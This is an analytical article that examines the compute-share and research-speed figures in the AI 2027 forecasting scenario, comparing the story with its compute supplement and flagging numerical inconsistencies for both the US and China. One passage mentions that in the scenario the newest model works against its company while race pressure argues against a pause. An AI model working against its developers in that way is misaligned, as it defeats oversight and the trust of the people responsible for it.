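# US and Chinese compute shares in AI 2027 and the research speedups drawn from them

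## What did AI 2027 say about compute and research speed in the US and China?

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It is a scenario of how AI might develop between mid-2025 and the end of 2027, written as a story with dated events and supported by numerical forecasts. In the story, AI companies build systems that can do AI research, and those systems speed up the work on their successors. In the faster of the two endings, AI surpasses humans at every cognitive task by December 2027. The United States and China race each other throughout, and much of the gap between them comes from computing power ("compute").

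Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, led the work on AI 2027. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, he wrote the content with Eli Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the advocacy group Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, who specialises in forecasting AI chip production and usage. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a livelier style.

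*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) uses two invented companies to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain is the leading American AI company, and DeepCent is the leading Chinese one. DeepCent later becomes the centre of a national project that pools China's researchers and chips. It stands in for whichever of China's strong projects comes out ahead, which the authors thought included those at DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba.

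Two of the research supplements that the team published alongside the story cover compute and research speed. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how many AI chips the world would have by the end of 2027, who would own and use them, and what a leading company would do with its share. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how much AI would speed up AI research, and so how quickly AI would go from doing all of a company's coding to outdoing humans at everything.

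### What compute does for AI research

An AI company needs chips to train its models. Training adjusts a model's billions or trillions of internal numbers until it performs well. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's new datacentres in late 2025 can complete a training run of 10²⁸ operations, 500 times as many, in 150 days.

Researchers also need chips to find out which ideas work, for example by trying a new training method on smaller models and comparing the results. Once AI models can do research themselves, the company needs chips to run them too.

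Dean expected a large shift in compute from training runs to research experiments. He estimated that in 2024 OpenAI put 40% of its compute into training runs, 4% into experiments and 1% into running AIs that helped its researchers. For the leading company in the third quarter of 2027, he projected 22% for training runs, 28% for experiments and 6% for AI workers. Most of the remainder goes to generating training data and serving customers. In his forecast, the share for AI workers stays small because the company soon has more research labour than it can use. Experiments then limit the pace of research, and running more AI workers would leave fewer chips for experiments.

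In AI 2027, research speed is limited by the compute available for experiments. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. By September the AIs are better researchers than any human, and AI 2027 still describes OpenBrain as heavily constrained by its compute for experiments. A rival that steals OpenBrain's model therefore gains AI researchers without gaining the compute for their experiments, which is roughly DeepCent's position by August.

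### Units of compute and kinds of share

In totaling the world's chips, Dean counts only AI-relevant compute, meaning chips above a performance threshold just below Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2021. A chip must reach at least 4,000 on Total Processing Performance, a measure of raw arithmetic speed, and that figure divided by the chip's area must be at least 4. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, scores about 15,800 and 19.4. Dean summarizes the threshold as including anything at least a quarter as efficient as an H100.

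Chips above the threshold still differ widely, so Dean expresses their processing power as an equivalent number of H100 chips, or H100e, based only on arithmetic speed. The scenario counts two million of Huawei's 910C chips as 800,000 H100e, or 0.4 each, and 60,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s as 450,000 H100e, or 7.5 each. There are about 33 times as many Huawei chips in this example, but they provide less than twice as many H100e.

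H100e is a better measure of compute for training than for running a finished model, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. Dean calls H100e a strong proxy for running models too, but he uses memory bandwidth instead when he estimates how many AI researchers a company could run. An H100e figure therefore doesn't give an exact count of AI researchers.

The compute stock is all the AI-relevant compute in use at a given date, measured in H100e. Dean put the world's stock at about 10 million H100e in March 2025 and projected 100 million by December 2027.

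An actor's share of that stock can mean quite different things, and the numbers change with the meaning:

- **Owner share** is the part of the world's compute stock that an actor owns. Microsoft owned about 13% at the start of Dean's forecast.
- **User share** is the part that an actor uses, whether it owns the chips or rents them. OpenAI used about 5% at the end of 2024, mainly on chips that Microsoft owned.
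- **AGI development share** is the part that an actor uses to build and run frontier AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match humans across most intellectual work.) Google had about 21% of the world's stock at the end of 2024, but Dean estimated that only around 30% of its chips worked on AGI development, which gives a share of about 6%. Most of the others ran recommendation systems and similar services.

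The same chip can count toward Microsoft's share of compute owned and OpenAI's share of compute used. A comparison between two actors is fair only if both shares measure ownership or both measure use. News reports about chip purchases usually concern ownership, while research speed depends on use.

### The progress multiplier

AI 2027 measures research speed by the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it. In the scenario, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, so it makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it.

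"Algorithms" here means all the methods that turn compute into capable models. Better methods give the same ability for less compute, or more ability for the same compute. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better methods and the other half to using more compute. The multiplier applies only to the first half, so AI progress as a whole speeds up by less than the multiplier. When OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, AI 2027 puts the overall speedup at about 5, since half of progress runs ten times as fast and the other half at its ordinary rate. The same averaging turns a multiplier of 25 into an overall speedup of about 13.

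The multiplier includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, so a multiplier of 10 means that research as a whole, not just coding, goes ten times as fast. It is relative to the progress human researchers would make alone. Suppose they would halve the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but the AIs would also run into diminishing returns 100 times sooner. AI 2027 guesses that progress in this example might level off after five to ten halvings.

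What the multiplier does not do is compare one company with another. A project with a multiplier of 25 is not necessarily improving 2.5 times as fast as a project with a multiplier of 10, because the two may have very different numbers of chips and researchers to begin with. Research pace is the better term for that comparison: how fast a project's algorithms improve in fact, with its own compute, staff and AIs. (The formal definition in the takeoff supplement pulls the two ideas further apart.)

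### The claims for August 2027

In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI efforts and builds a guarded datacentre complex, the Centralized Development Zone, at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2. At that point OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute, and the other American companies together have five times DeepCent's.

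Six months later the White House grasps how fast AI research has become, and the authors take stock of both sides.

| August 2027 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading project's share of world compute | OpenBrain: 20% | DeepCent: 10% |
| Whole country's share of world compute | All US companies: 70% | 10% |
| Progress multiplier | 25 | 10 |
| Research pace | OpenBrain's pace | Half of OpenBrain's pace |
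| Position in the race | Leading | Two months behind |

AI 2027 says that DeepCent moves at half of OpenBrain's pace "mainly due to the compute deficit". DeepCent also has half of OpenBrain's compute, so the sentence seems to imply that pace is proportional to compute. But the two companies' multipliers differ by a factor of 2.5, not 2. The gap is small and may just be rounding in a story, but it suggests that the figures for compute, pace and multipliers did not all come from one formula.

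OpenBrain's 20% is the share of the world's compute that it uses. Dean projected that the leading company would use about 20% at the end of 2027 but own only about 6%. The story gives 10% as both China's share and DeepCent's. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in the main text that DeepCent now uses almost all Chinese compute, but add in a note that 60% of it is in the central zone and that DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere. That gives DeepCent 75% of China's compute, or about 7.5% of the world's, which is a little more than a third of OpenBrain's share.

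These figures shape the plot. American officials draft a plan to seize the datacentres of OpenBrain's domestic competitors, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. In the autumn, when OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the newest model is working against the company, those in favour of carrying on argue that DeepCent is only two months behind. A pause would have looked much less risky if China were weaker in the story.

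### How sure the authors were

Dean rated the compute supplement's forecasts of chip production and of distribution among companies and countries "uncertain but informed" because they rest on public information, though that information is limited for distribution. He called the breakdown of how a leading company uses its compute a best guess, not an informed forecast. The breakdown also depends on AI advancing as quickly as it does in the story, while the production and distribution estimates mostly do not. The 20% and 10% figures are therefore better supported than the 28% for experiments.

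The research speed multipliers are even less certain. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. AI 2027 also treats everything after 2026 as much less grounded than what comes before, and says the developments of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times faster or slower. When it was published, the forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

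In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that compute growth was mostly on pace but the research speedup was behind. By November, the speedup looked ahead of schedule instead. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) discussed an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If METR is right, they wrote, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI progress.

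Whether the compute shares are right and whether the speedups follow from them are separate questions. OpenBrain's 20% and China's 10% might be accurate even if the speedups of 25 and 10 rest on little more than judgment. Or the shares might be quite wrong but hardly matter, if a project with half the compute can still do research at much more than half the pace.

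## How was the leading American company's share estimated?

Dean estimated OpenBrain's 20% share by combining a forecast of how many AI chips the world would have with an estimate of how many of them the leading company would use. He had fairly good industry data on the world's stock. For the leading company, he had a news report of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024, and he based the rise from there to 20% mostly on his judgement about where the money would go.

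### The world's compute stock

Dean's estimate starts from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and reaches 100 million by the end of 2027. That is growth of about 2.25x a year, a bit slower at first and faster in 2027.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency of new chips (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip output, in H100-sized chips | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
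| New compute (H100e) | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| World stock at year-end (H100e) | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |

New compute is chip output times efficiency. In 2025, 9 million H100-sized chips at 1.22 times the H100's efficiency provide 11 million H100e. The stock usually rises by a little less than the new compute, because Dean assumed that chips stay usable for about four years.

The estimate of 5 million H100e for 2024 starts from a report implying that Nvidia shipped about 3 million. Dean added roughly 2 million for other makers, mainly Google, Amazon and AMD. As a rough check, he compared Nvidia's chip revenue that year, about $100 billion, with the perhaps $180 billion that companies spent on AI chips, which put Nvidia's share of spending at a little under 60%.

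The growth rate of 2.25x is the product of two others: 1.35x a year for chip efficiency (processing power per unit of chip area) and 1.65x for chip output. Dean took the 1.35x from a historical trend measured by the research institute Epoch AI and compared it with Nvidia's plans. He expected the Rubin chip, which he thought would be standard by 2027, to have six times the H100's processing power on 2.4 times the area, a 2.5-fold gain in three years, or about 1.35x a year. Nvidia published more details of Rubin too late for Dean to use. In forum comments under the name romeo, he noted that his figure for the gain over the previous generation, about 2x after adjusting for size, still agreed with a reader's calculation.

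AI chip output depends on the supply of silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Factories print processors on the wafers, and advanced packaging joins each processor to stacks of memory so that data can move between them quickly. Wafers were plentiful. In 2023 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could have made about 70 million H100-sized chips on its two most advanced production lines, and AI chips took up about 2 million of that, or 3%. Dean calculated that even if AI chip output doubled every year, it would need at most about 40% of that capacity by 2027.

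Packaging and memory were much tighter constraints. AI chips already used most of TSMC's advanced packaging, so little capacity could be diverted from other products. Supply of both had grown 2.5x from 2023 to 2024, but TSMC planned to expand packaging by only 1.6x a year through 2026. SK Hynix, which makes about 60% of high-bandwidth memory, projected that demand would grow at the same rate. Dean expected both companies to beat those figures and double their capacity each year. He then divided that growth rate by 1.2, because newer chips are harder to package and newer memory has more layers, and arrived at about 1.65x. Both adjustments are judgement calls, but they nearly cancel out, leaving his rate very close to the suppliers' 1.6x.

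A small part of the 100 million depends on the story. Dean raised his estimate of chip efficiency in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 because he expected AI to help design specialised chips by then. Without that increase, the year's output would be 55 million H100e instead of 60 million.

Dean expected wafer supply to limit chip output after 2027, slowing its growth to about 1.25x a year. *Europe 2031* (2026), a scenario with a compute forecast that builds on his, projects that growth in total compute will fall from about 2.2x a year now to 1.25x by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns. Dean's forecast of the world's compute stock looks decent so far. He predicted 18 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates there were about 16 million.

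### Who owns the chips

For 2024, Dean used figures from the market research firm Omdia on what the largest American buyers spent on servers. He estimated how much compute each company gained, partly from reports of chip purchases, and divided its spending by that amount to get a cost per H100e. The result was about $39,000 for Microsoft but only about $22,000 for Google, which Dean attributed to Google's in-house chips, TPUs.

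For 2025 he reversed the calculation. He took companies' announced budgets, estimated how much of each would go to AI servers, and divided that amount by a lower cost of $20,000 to $23,000 per H100e.

| Company | Server spending, 2024 | H100e gained, 2024 | Forecast AI server spending, 2025 | Forecast H100e gained, 2025 | Owner share, end of 2024 | Forecast owner share, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
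| Microsoft | $32B | 0.8M | $56B | 2.4M | 13% | 18% |
| Google | $22B | 1.0M | $44B | 2.2M | 21% | 18% |
| Amazon | $26B | 0.7M | $48B | 2.2M | about 16% | 18% |
| Meta | $20B | 0.55M | $35B | 1.6M | 12% | 9% |
| xAI | $7B | 0.2M | $30B | 1.3M | 2% | 9% |

(Amazon's 16% is what the other owners' shares leave over.)

Even the 2024 figures involve a good deal of inference. According to Fortune (2024), Omdia estimated that Amazon bought about 196,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) that year, Google 169,000 and Meta 224,000. The gains Dean gives for these companies are much larger, so most of the difference must come from chips they designed themselves. That is easy to believe of Google, which was already on its sixth generation of TPUs, but less certain for Amazon. Dean mentions a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips that Amazon had recently provided to Anthropic,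 but Epoch AI, in an early estimate of the world's Nvidia chips, found no public evidence that Amazon, Meta or Microsoft had deployed their own chips at large scale.

Omdia's spending figures may include ordinary servers as well as AI servers. Dean labels them as spending on AI servers, while Xataka On's *This Is How Many Chips Microsoft, Meta, and Tesla Purchased From Nvidia* reports nearly the same amounts for Microsoft and Amazon as spending on servers in general. If they do include ordinary servers, the companies paid less per H100e than Dean calculated and spent a smaller share of their budgets on AI than he thought. These two errors would partly offset each other in a forecast.

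The 2025 budgets were public: $80 billion at Microsoft, $75 billion at Google, $100 billion at Amazon and $65 billion at Meta. Dean guessed how much of each budget would go to AI servers, and he raised all four proportions from their 2024 levels. Microsoft's went from 55% to 70% and Amazon's from 33% to 48%. If he had kept the 2024 proportions, his estimate of the four companies' combined spending on AI servers would have been about $141 billion instead of $183 billion.

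The result looks too high. The five companies gain 9.7 million H100e in 2025, while the whole world's stock grows by only 9.5 million. This is technically possible, since the world makes 11 million that year and some old chips drop out, but it leaves just 1.3 million for China, Oracle, the smaller cloud companies and everyone else. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) cites disclosures by Nvidia that its four or five largest customers made up only about half of its data-centre business. If Nvidia supplies 60% of the world's AI compute, as Dean assumed for 2024, and the largest companies take half of that plus every chip from every other maker, they would get 70% of new compute, compared with the 88% that Dean's figures imply.

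Dean had no budgets for 2027, so he based his estimates on which companies would have the demand and the money. He expected Microsoft to build for OpenAI and Amazon to build for Anthropic. He expected Google's share to slip because it already had so much compute, and Meta's because its mostly open models would earn too little to justify faster building. He also expected xAI to spend around $100 billion on hardware by 2027. The combined share of all other American owners, including Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, would fall from 18% to 9%.

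That leaves the leading AI company's own datacentres, which he expected it to start building in late 2026. Their 6% does have visible arithmetic behind it, since $90 billion buys 6 million H100e at a forecast cost of $15,000 each. Owning datacentres would be a change from current practice, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* attributes virtually all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity to their cloud partners. But the company could still reach 20% by renting if its partners built enough.

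### OpenAI's 5% in 2024

To estimate the leading company's user share, Dean started from a New York Times report that OpenAI expected to spend $5.4 billion on computing in 2024, and used a rental price to convert that spending into a number of chips. His comments as romeo show the method with a slightly higher cost estimate of $6 billion. At $2.50 an hour for each H100, that would rent 274,000 of them for a full year. At the same price, $5.4 billion would rent 246,000, close to the 250,000 in the supplement.

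But that is an average for the year, and OpenAI was growing quickly. Dean assumed that it finished the year with 460,000 chips, or 5.4% of the world's 8.5 million. No report establishes this year-end number, and he guessed around 400,000 in the forum comment, which would be 4.7%. If OpenAI rented chips at $2 an hour each, it had a quarter more than Dean thought, and its year-end share was nearly 7%. So 5% seems about right, with an error of perhaps a percentage point or two.

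Even in Dean's own estimates, Google had slightly more compute for frontier AI (6%) than OpenAI. Anthropic had about 4% and xAI 2%.

### From 5% to 20%

Dean gives the leading company's share of the world's compute during each of the scenario's training runs. The last column shows that share multiplied by the world's total compute.

| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Leading company's share | Leading company's compute (H100e) |
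|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10M | 6% | 0.6M |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18M | 9% | 1.6M |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38M | 14% | 5.3M |
| Agent-3 | Mar 2027 – Aug 2027 | 60M | 16% | 9.6M |
| Agent-4 | Aug 2027 – Dec 2027 | 80M | 18% | 14.4M |

By the end of December 2027 the share is 15–20%, or 15–20 million H100e.

The trend is for the world's compute stock to grow 2.25x a year and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5x a year, so the company's compute grows about 3.4x a year. Over three years that is roughly 40x, which takes OpenAI's 460,000 H100e to about 18 million. Elsewhere in the supplement, Dean puts the growth of the share at 1.4x a year instead. After three years, a 5% share reaches 17% at 1.5x a year but only 14% at 1.4x, and reaching 20% takes almost 1.6x. Errors in the starting share grow in the same way, so one percentage point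 in 2024 becomes three or four by the end of 2027.

Dean expected the leading company's share to rise because it would have more money to spend on compute. He projected that its revenue would grow from $4 billion in 2024 to $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, when its compute would cost about $100 billion. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, looked at how long the fastest-growing companies had taken to go from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue. It found that four years would be a record, though in line with a trend towards shorter times.

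The 20% therefore depends on the rest of the scenario. Commenting as romeo, Dean defended the $140 billion as plausible if AI becomes as capable as it does in AI 2027, but agreed that it isn't a good median forecast otherwise. If AI advances more slowly, the leading company probably can't pay for a fifth of the world's compute unless investors fund it well ahead of revenue.

If the company uses 20% of the world's compute stock and owns 6%, it would also have to find the other 14% to rent. OpenAI's suppliers in 2024 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. In Dean's 2027 forecast, Microsoft owns 18%, and the group that includes Oracle and CoreWeave owns 9%. OpenAI would therefore need about half of the combined 27%. That seems feasible, but Microsoft would have to build largely for OpenAI.

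Dean assumed that OpenAI would lead in 2027 only to illustrate how the compute might be divided. OpenBrain is whichever company is ahead. In a comment about revenue, romeo described it as roughly the maximum of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and so on, with "ahead" meaning the company whose AI speeds up research the most. A fair test of the 20% should look at the actual leader, even if that isn't OpenAI, and allow for the leader usually having a larger share than one would have predicted for any particular company.

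In a note on ownership, Dean writes that his figures for the leading company "can really be viewed as the top 1-3 AI companies". His summary gives the largest two or three companies 15–20% each. His detailed user shares put two companies in that range, OpenAI at 20% and Google's AGI development at 16%, with Anthropic at 11%. On these numbers, OpenBrain's nearest American rival has four-fifths as much compute as OpenBrain, so compute alone can't explain much of OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals.

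### Where the figures disagree

The scenario's 20% for August 2027 is higher than the supplement's figure for that month. Dean's path puts the leading company's share at 16% in the training run that ends in August and 18% in the one that starts then, and 20% is the top of his range for December. With a world stock of about 70 million H100e in August, OpenBrain would have around 12 million instead of the 14 million implied by the flat 20% that the website still gives.

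The story also gives OpenBrain a larger share than the supplement does in earlier periods. A note in *AI 2027* puts the company at 2.5 million H100e in late 2025, which would be 14% of Dean's world stock, while his own projection gives it 9%. For 2026, a panel of statistics in *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain 6 of the 38 gigawatts that AI uses worldwide (16%) and $200 billion of the $1 trillion cost of active compute (20%), compared with 14% in the supplement. None of these gaps is large compared with the uncertainty in the forecast, but the story's figure is higher each time. About 17% is a better reading of Dean's work for August 2027. If China has 10%, that makes OpenBrain's advantage 1.7x instead of 2x.

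The scenario's 70% for all American companies doesn't match the supplement either. Dean's owner shares for December 2027 give American companies 87% of the world's compute, and his user shares give them between 76% and 80%. The 70% seems to follow from the scenario's ratios for February 2027, when OpenBrain has twice as much compute as DeepCent and the other American companies together have five times as much. With DeepCent at 10%, OpenBrain would have 20% and the other American companies 50%.

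Some of the supplement's smaller figures conflict, though this doesn't change the figure for the leading company. Dean lists xAI as owning 9% of the world's compute in 2027 but using 12%, although he writes that it uses exactly what it owns. The intended number is probably 9%, since the user shares would then add up to roughly 100% instead of roughly 103%. He also lists Meta as owning 9%, but the 7.5 million H100e beside that figure would be 7.5% of the world's stock.

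The scenario itself contains a more serious error. A note to the September 2027 chapter of *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's project at 100 million H100e. That is Dean's forecast for the entire world three months later, and about seven times the amount on his path for the leading company. It is unclear whether the AI Futures Project has corrected the note.

The number also matters to the story. According to the note, Agent-4 needs 4 × 10²⁸ operations to acquire ten human lifetimes' worth of knowledge, and training it occupies a large part of the project's chips for about three weeks. That is about right for 100 million H100e, which perform 4 × 10²² operations a second at 40% of their top speed. With 14 million H100e, the same training would take nearly 12 weeks even if OpenBrain used every chip it had. The problem doesn't arise in the supplement, where Dean's table of training runs lists a much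 smaller run for Agent-4, about 10²⁸ operations on top of the earlier training.

One critic, the blogger Dave Friedman, took the 100 million at face value and calculated that OpenBrain would need 70 gigawatts of continuous power, which is more than Dean projected for all the world's AI datacentres combined. A commenter replied that the supplement gives OpenBrain 18% of 80 million, or about 14 million H100e.

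## How was China's share estimated, and what does it count?

China's 10% share matters as much to the gap between OpenBrain and DeepCent as OpenBrain's 20% does, but less evidence supports it. Dean estimates how much compute China's four largest technology companies own and guesses how much more Chinese users rent or smuggle. He expects the total to hardly change by the end of 2027.

AI 2027 puts China's share of the world's compute at 14%, 13%, 12% or 10%, depending on the passage. The figures differ partly because they count different things: chips that Chinese companies own, chips that they use in any country, chips located in China, or chips used for frontier AI. Some figures are also inconsistent with each other.

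### Compute used in 2024

Dean's list of compute owners has a single Chinese entry, a "Big Four" of ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. He estimated that together they owned 9% of compute at the end of 2024, or about 770,000 H100e. He put another 9% under "rest of the world", his category for owners outside the United States and the Big Four.

He assumed that China used nearly everything the Big Four owned and about half of what the rest of the world owned. Much of the rest of the world's compute was in Malaysia and Singapore, and he thought Chinese companies were probably using it there or smuggling the chips into China. 9% plus half of 9% is 13.5%, which he rounded to 14%, or 1.2 million H100e.

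A third of this estimate depends on an assumption about how much of the rest of the world's compute China uses, for which Dean gives no data. China's user share would be 11% if it used a quarter of that compute and 16% if it used three quarters.

The category also mixes foreign owners with Chinese ones. Dean calls his list exhaustive, but it has no entry for Chinese owners outside the Big Four, so their chips, including DeepSeek's, must count as the rest of the world's. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a follow-up post on the US-China compute gap, puts DeepSeek at barely 1% of the world's compute. That alone could be about a fifth of the 4.5 percentage points that Dean adds for Malaysia, Singapore and smuggling.

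Other estimates from the same period are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives China 12% of total compute capacity and the United States 77%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts China at around 15% and the United States at around 75% in March 2025. The AI Futures Project's follow-up post also uses 15% and 75%, and cites a study of more than 500 AI supercomputers as agreeing with those figures.

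The supercomputer figures are based on location, so a Malaysian datacentre that ByteDance rents adds to China's share in Dean's estimate but not in the supercomputer data. Without compute abroad, Dean's figure for China would be between 9% and 13.5%, a bit lower than the supercomputer figure. The supercomputer data has problems too, since it shows China at about 40% in early 2022, possibly only because it covered so few systems. A share in the low to middle teens seems about right for the start of the forecast, but the close match between 14% and 15% is partly luck.

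### The forecast for 2027

Dean expected the Big Four's owner share to dip from 9% to 8% by the end of 2027. Export controls would make it slightly harder for them to buy chips, but he assumed that enforcement would stay poor and that China would produce many of its own chips, about three years behind Nvidia's in quality. He put China's total use at around 13% and expected 90% of it to go to AGI development, which gives China an AGI development share of 12%.

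He doesn't show how he arrived at 13%. In his forecast, the rest of the world's owner share falls from 9% to 5%, so the method he used for 2024 would give a lower total:

8% + ½ × 5% = 10.5%

This is very close to the 10% in the story. It is inferred from Dean's owner shares, not calculated by Dean, so the match could be a coincidence. To reach 13% by the same method, China would have to use all of the rest of the world's compute, including everything European, Japanese and Gulf companies own. The extra 2.5 points more likely represent smuggled chips. Dean writes that smuggling to Chinese companies outside the Big Four makes the country's total significantly higher, but he doesn't say by how much.

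His starting point for AGI development is inconsistent too. In one passage, China devotes 20% of its compute, or 3% of the world's, to AGI development in late 2024. In another, the starting point is 40% of China's compute and 2% of the world's. But 40% of China's 14% share would be almost 6% of the world's compute.

The error doesn't affect the 12% for 2027, which depends only on the 13% and the 90%, but it changes how large an increase Dean was forecasting. China's compute for frontier AI would have to quadruple as a share of the world's if it started from 3%, but only double from 6%. The 90% is less extreme than it looks, since Dean expected Google to go from 30% to 90% over the same period.

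| Share of world compute | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | End of 2024 | Chips the Big Four own |
| 14% | End of 2024 | Chips China uses, at home or abroad |
| 3% (or 2%) | End of 2024 | Chips China uses for AGI development |
| 12% | Mid-2026 | Chips in China |
| 10% | August 2027 | China's compute, and also DeepCent's |
| 8% | End of 2027 | Chips the Big Four own |
| 13% | End of 2027 | Chips China uses, at home or abroad |
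| 12% | End of 2027 | Chips China uses for AGI development |

(The supplement's summary adds to the confusion by calling 12% China's share of all compute.)

Rented chips in Malaysia are about as useful to an ordinary company as chips at home, but they would be much less useful to the national project in *AI 2027*. DeepCent leaves out any site without hardened security because it fears American cyberattacks, and the United States could press foreign datacentres to stop serving it. The compute inside China is therefore the best measure of what DeepCent could pool, and its share should be smaller than Dean's 13%.

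### The chip count for mid-2026

A note in AI 2027 estimates the compute inside China directly. It puts the total at 3 million H100e in mid-2026, up from 1.5 million a year earlier, and divides the increase among three sources:

| Source | Chips | H100e | Part of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 | 30% |
| Huawei 910Cs | 2 million | 800,000 | 53% |
| Legal imports, such as Nvidia's H20 | 1 million | 250,000 | 17% |

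The total is roughly consistent with the 12% share in the main text. Dean's year-end forecasts imply a world stock of around 27 million H100e in mid-2026, and China's 3 million would be 11% of that. In mid-2025, China's 1.5 million would have been 12% of about 12 million.

The figures for the individual sources are less reliable. The smuggling figure is based on China obtaining 450,000 H100e in a single year, while Epoch AI found that all public allegations of diverted or missing chips added up to almost 300,000 by the end of 2025.

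The scenario's value of 0.4 H100e for each Huawei 910C is also in doubt. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a system in which 384 of these chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. That is about 7.8 × 10¹⁴ per chip, compared with 10¹⁵ for an H100, so a 910C should count as almost 0.8 H100e. RAND's commentary implies a similar value, since it estimates that China would need 300,000 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which Dean rates at 2.5 H100e each. If China really gained 2 million 910Cs, they would add 1.6 million H100e instead of 800,000, bringing China's total to 3.8 million, or 14% of the world's stock.

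But the 2 million may be a count of dies, the pieces of silicon that go into each chip, and a 910C contains two. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC made 2.9 million dies for Huawei, enough for 800,000 of the older 910B and 1.05 million 910Cs. Two million dies would make 1 million 910Cs, and at 0.8 H100e each, those come to the 800,000 H100e in the note. Huawei also seems to have had too little high-bandwidth memory for 2 million 910Cs, since Patel and colleagues put its stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for only 1.6 million. So the note probably has the wrong number of chips but about the right amount of compute.

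Legal imports may not belong in China's total, because the H20 seems to fall below Dean's threshold for AI-relevant compute, a Total Processing Performance of 4,000. IFP, a think tank in Washington, rates the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the H20 would score around 2,700. Without the year's legal imports, China's total would be 2.75 million H100e, or 10% of the world's stock.

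But that would underrate what those chips can do. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, the H20 is 20% faster than an H100 at running finished models. Nvidia designed it to comply with limits on arithmetic speed, but it can still move data quickly. A million H20s would add little to DeepCent's training runs, but they could run a great many AI researchers.

Counting Huawei's chips at the higher value or excluding the H20s moves China's share between about 10% and 14%. Every figure the supplement and the story give for China's total falls in that range, so the chip count is too rough to show which is best.

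### How a country's share becomes DeepCent's

China's compute helps DeepCent only if DeepCent can use it. In 2024 no Chinese company had nearly as much compute as the American leaders. If the Big Four owned equal parts of their 9%, each had a little over 2%, while OpenAI used 5% and Google owned 21%.

In AI 2027, the Chinese government closes much of this gap by merging the country's AI projects. By mid-2026, a DeepCent-led collective uses almost 50% of China's AI-relevant compute. At first the companies mostly share ideas while they finish their existing work. By the end of the year they share model weights and divide up tasks, so that one datacentre might train a new model while another runs experiments.

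The rest of the compute stays outside the Centralized Development Zone because it runs recommendation algorithms and other services, or because it sits in many small clusters. New chips are easier to redirect, and more than 80% of them go to the zone in mid-2026, more than 90% by the end of the year and close to 100% by the summer of 2027. The other new chips go to companies that had already placed large orders and don't want to give everything to the national effort.

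The story gives the zone's compute and its share of China's total for February and August 2027, so China's total can be calculated for both dates. In February the zone has 2 million H100e, or 40% of the country's compute, so China must have 5 million. In August it has 5 million, or 60%, which puts China's total at about 8.3 million. The world figures below again follow from Dean's year-end forecasts.

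| Date | China's compute (H100e) | World stock (H100e) | China's share | Centralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 1.5M | 12M | 12% | Not yet begun |
| Mid-2026 | 3M | 27M | 11% | Almost 50% in the collective |
| February 2027 | 5M | 45M | 11% | 40% in the zone |
| August 2027 | 8.3M | 70M | 12% | 60% in the zone, plus 15% that DeepCent uses elsewhere |

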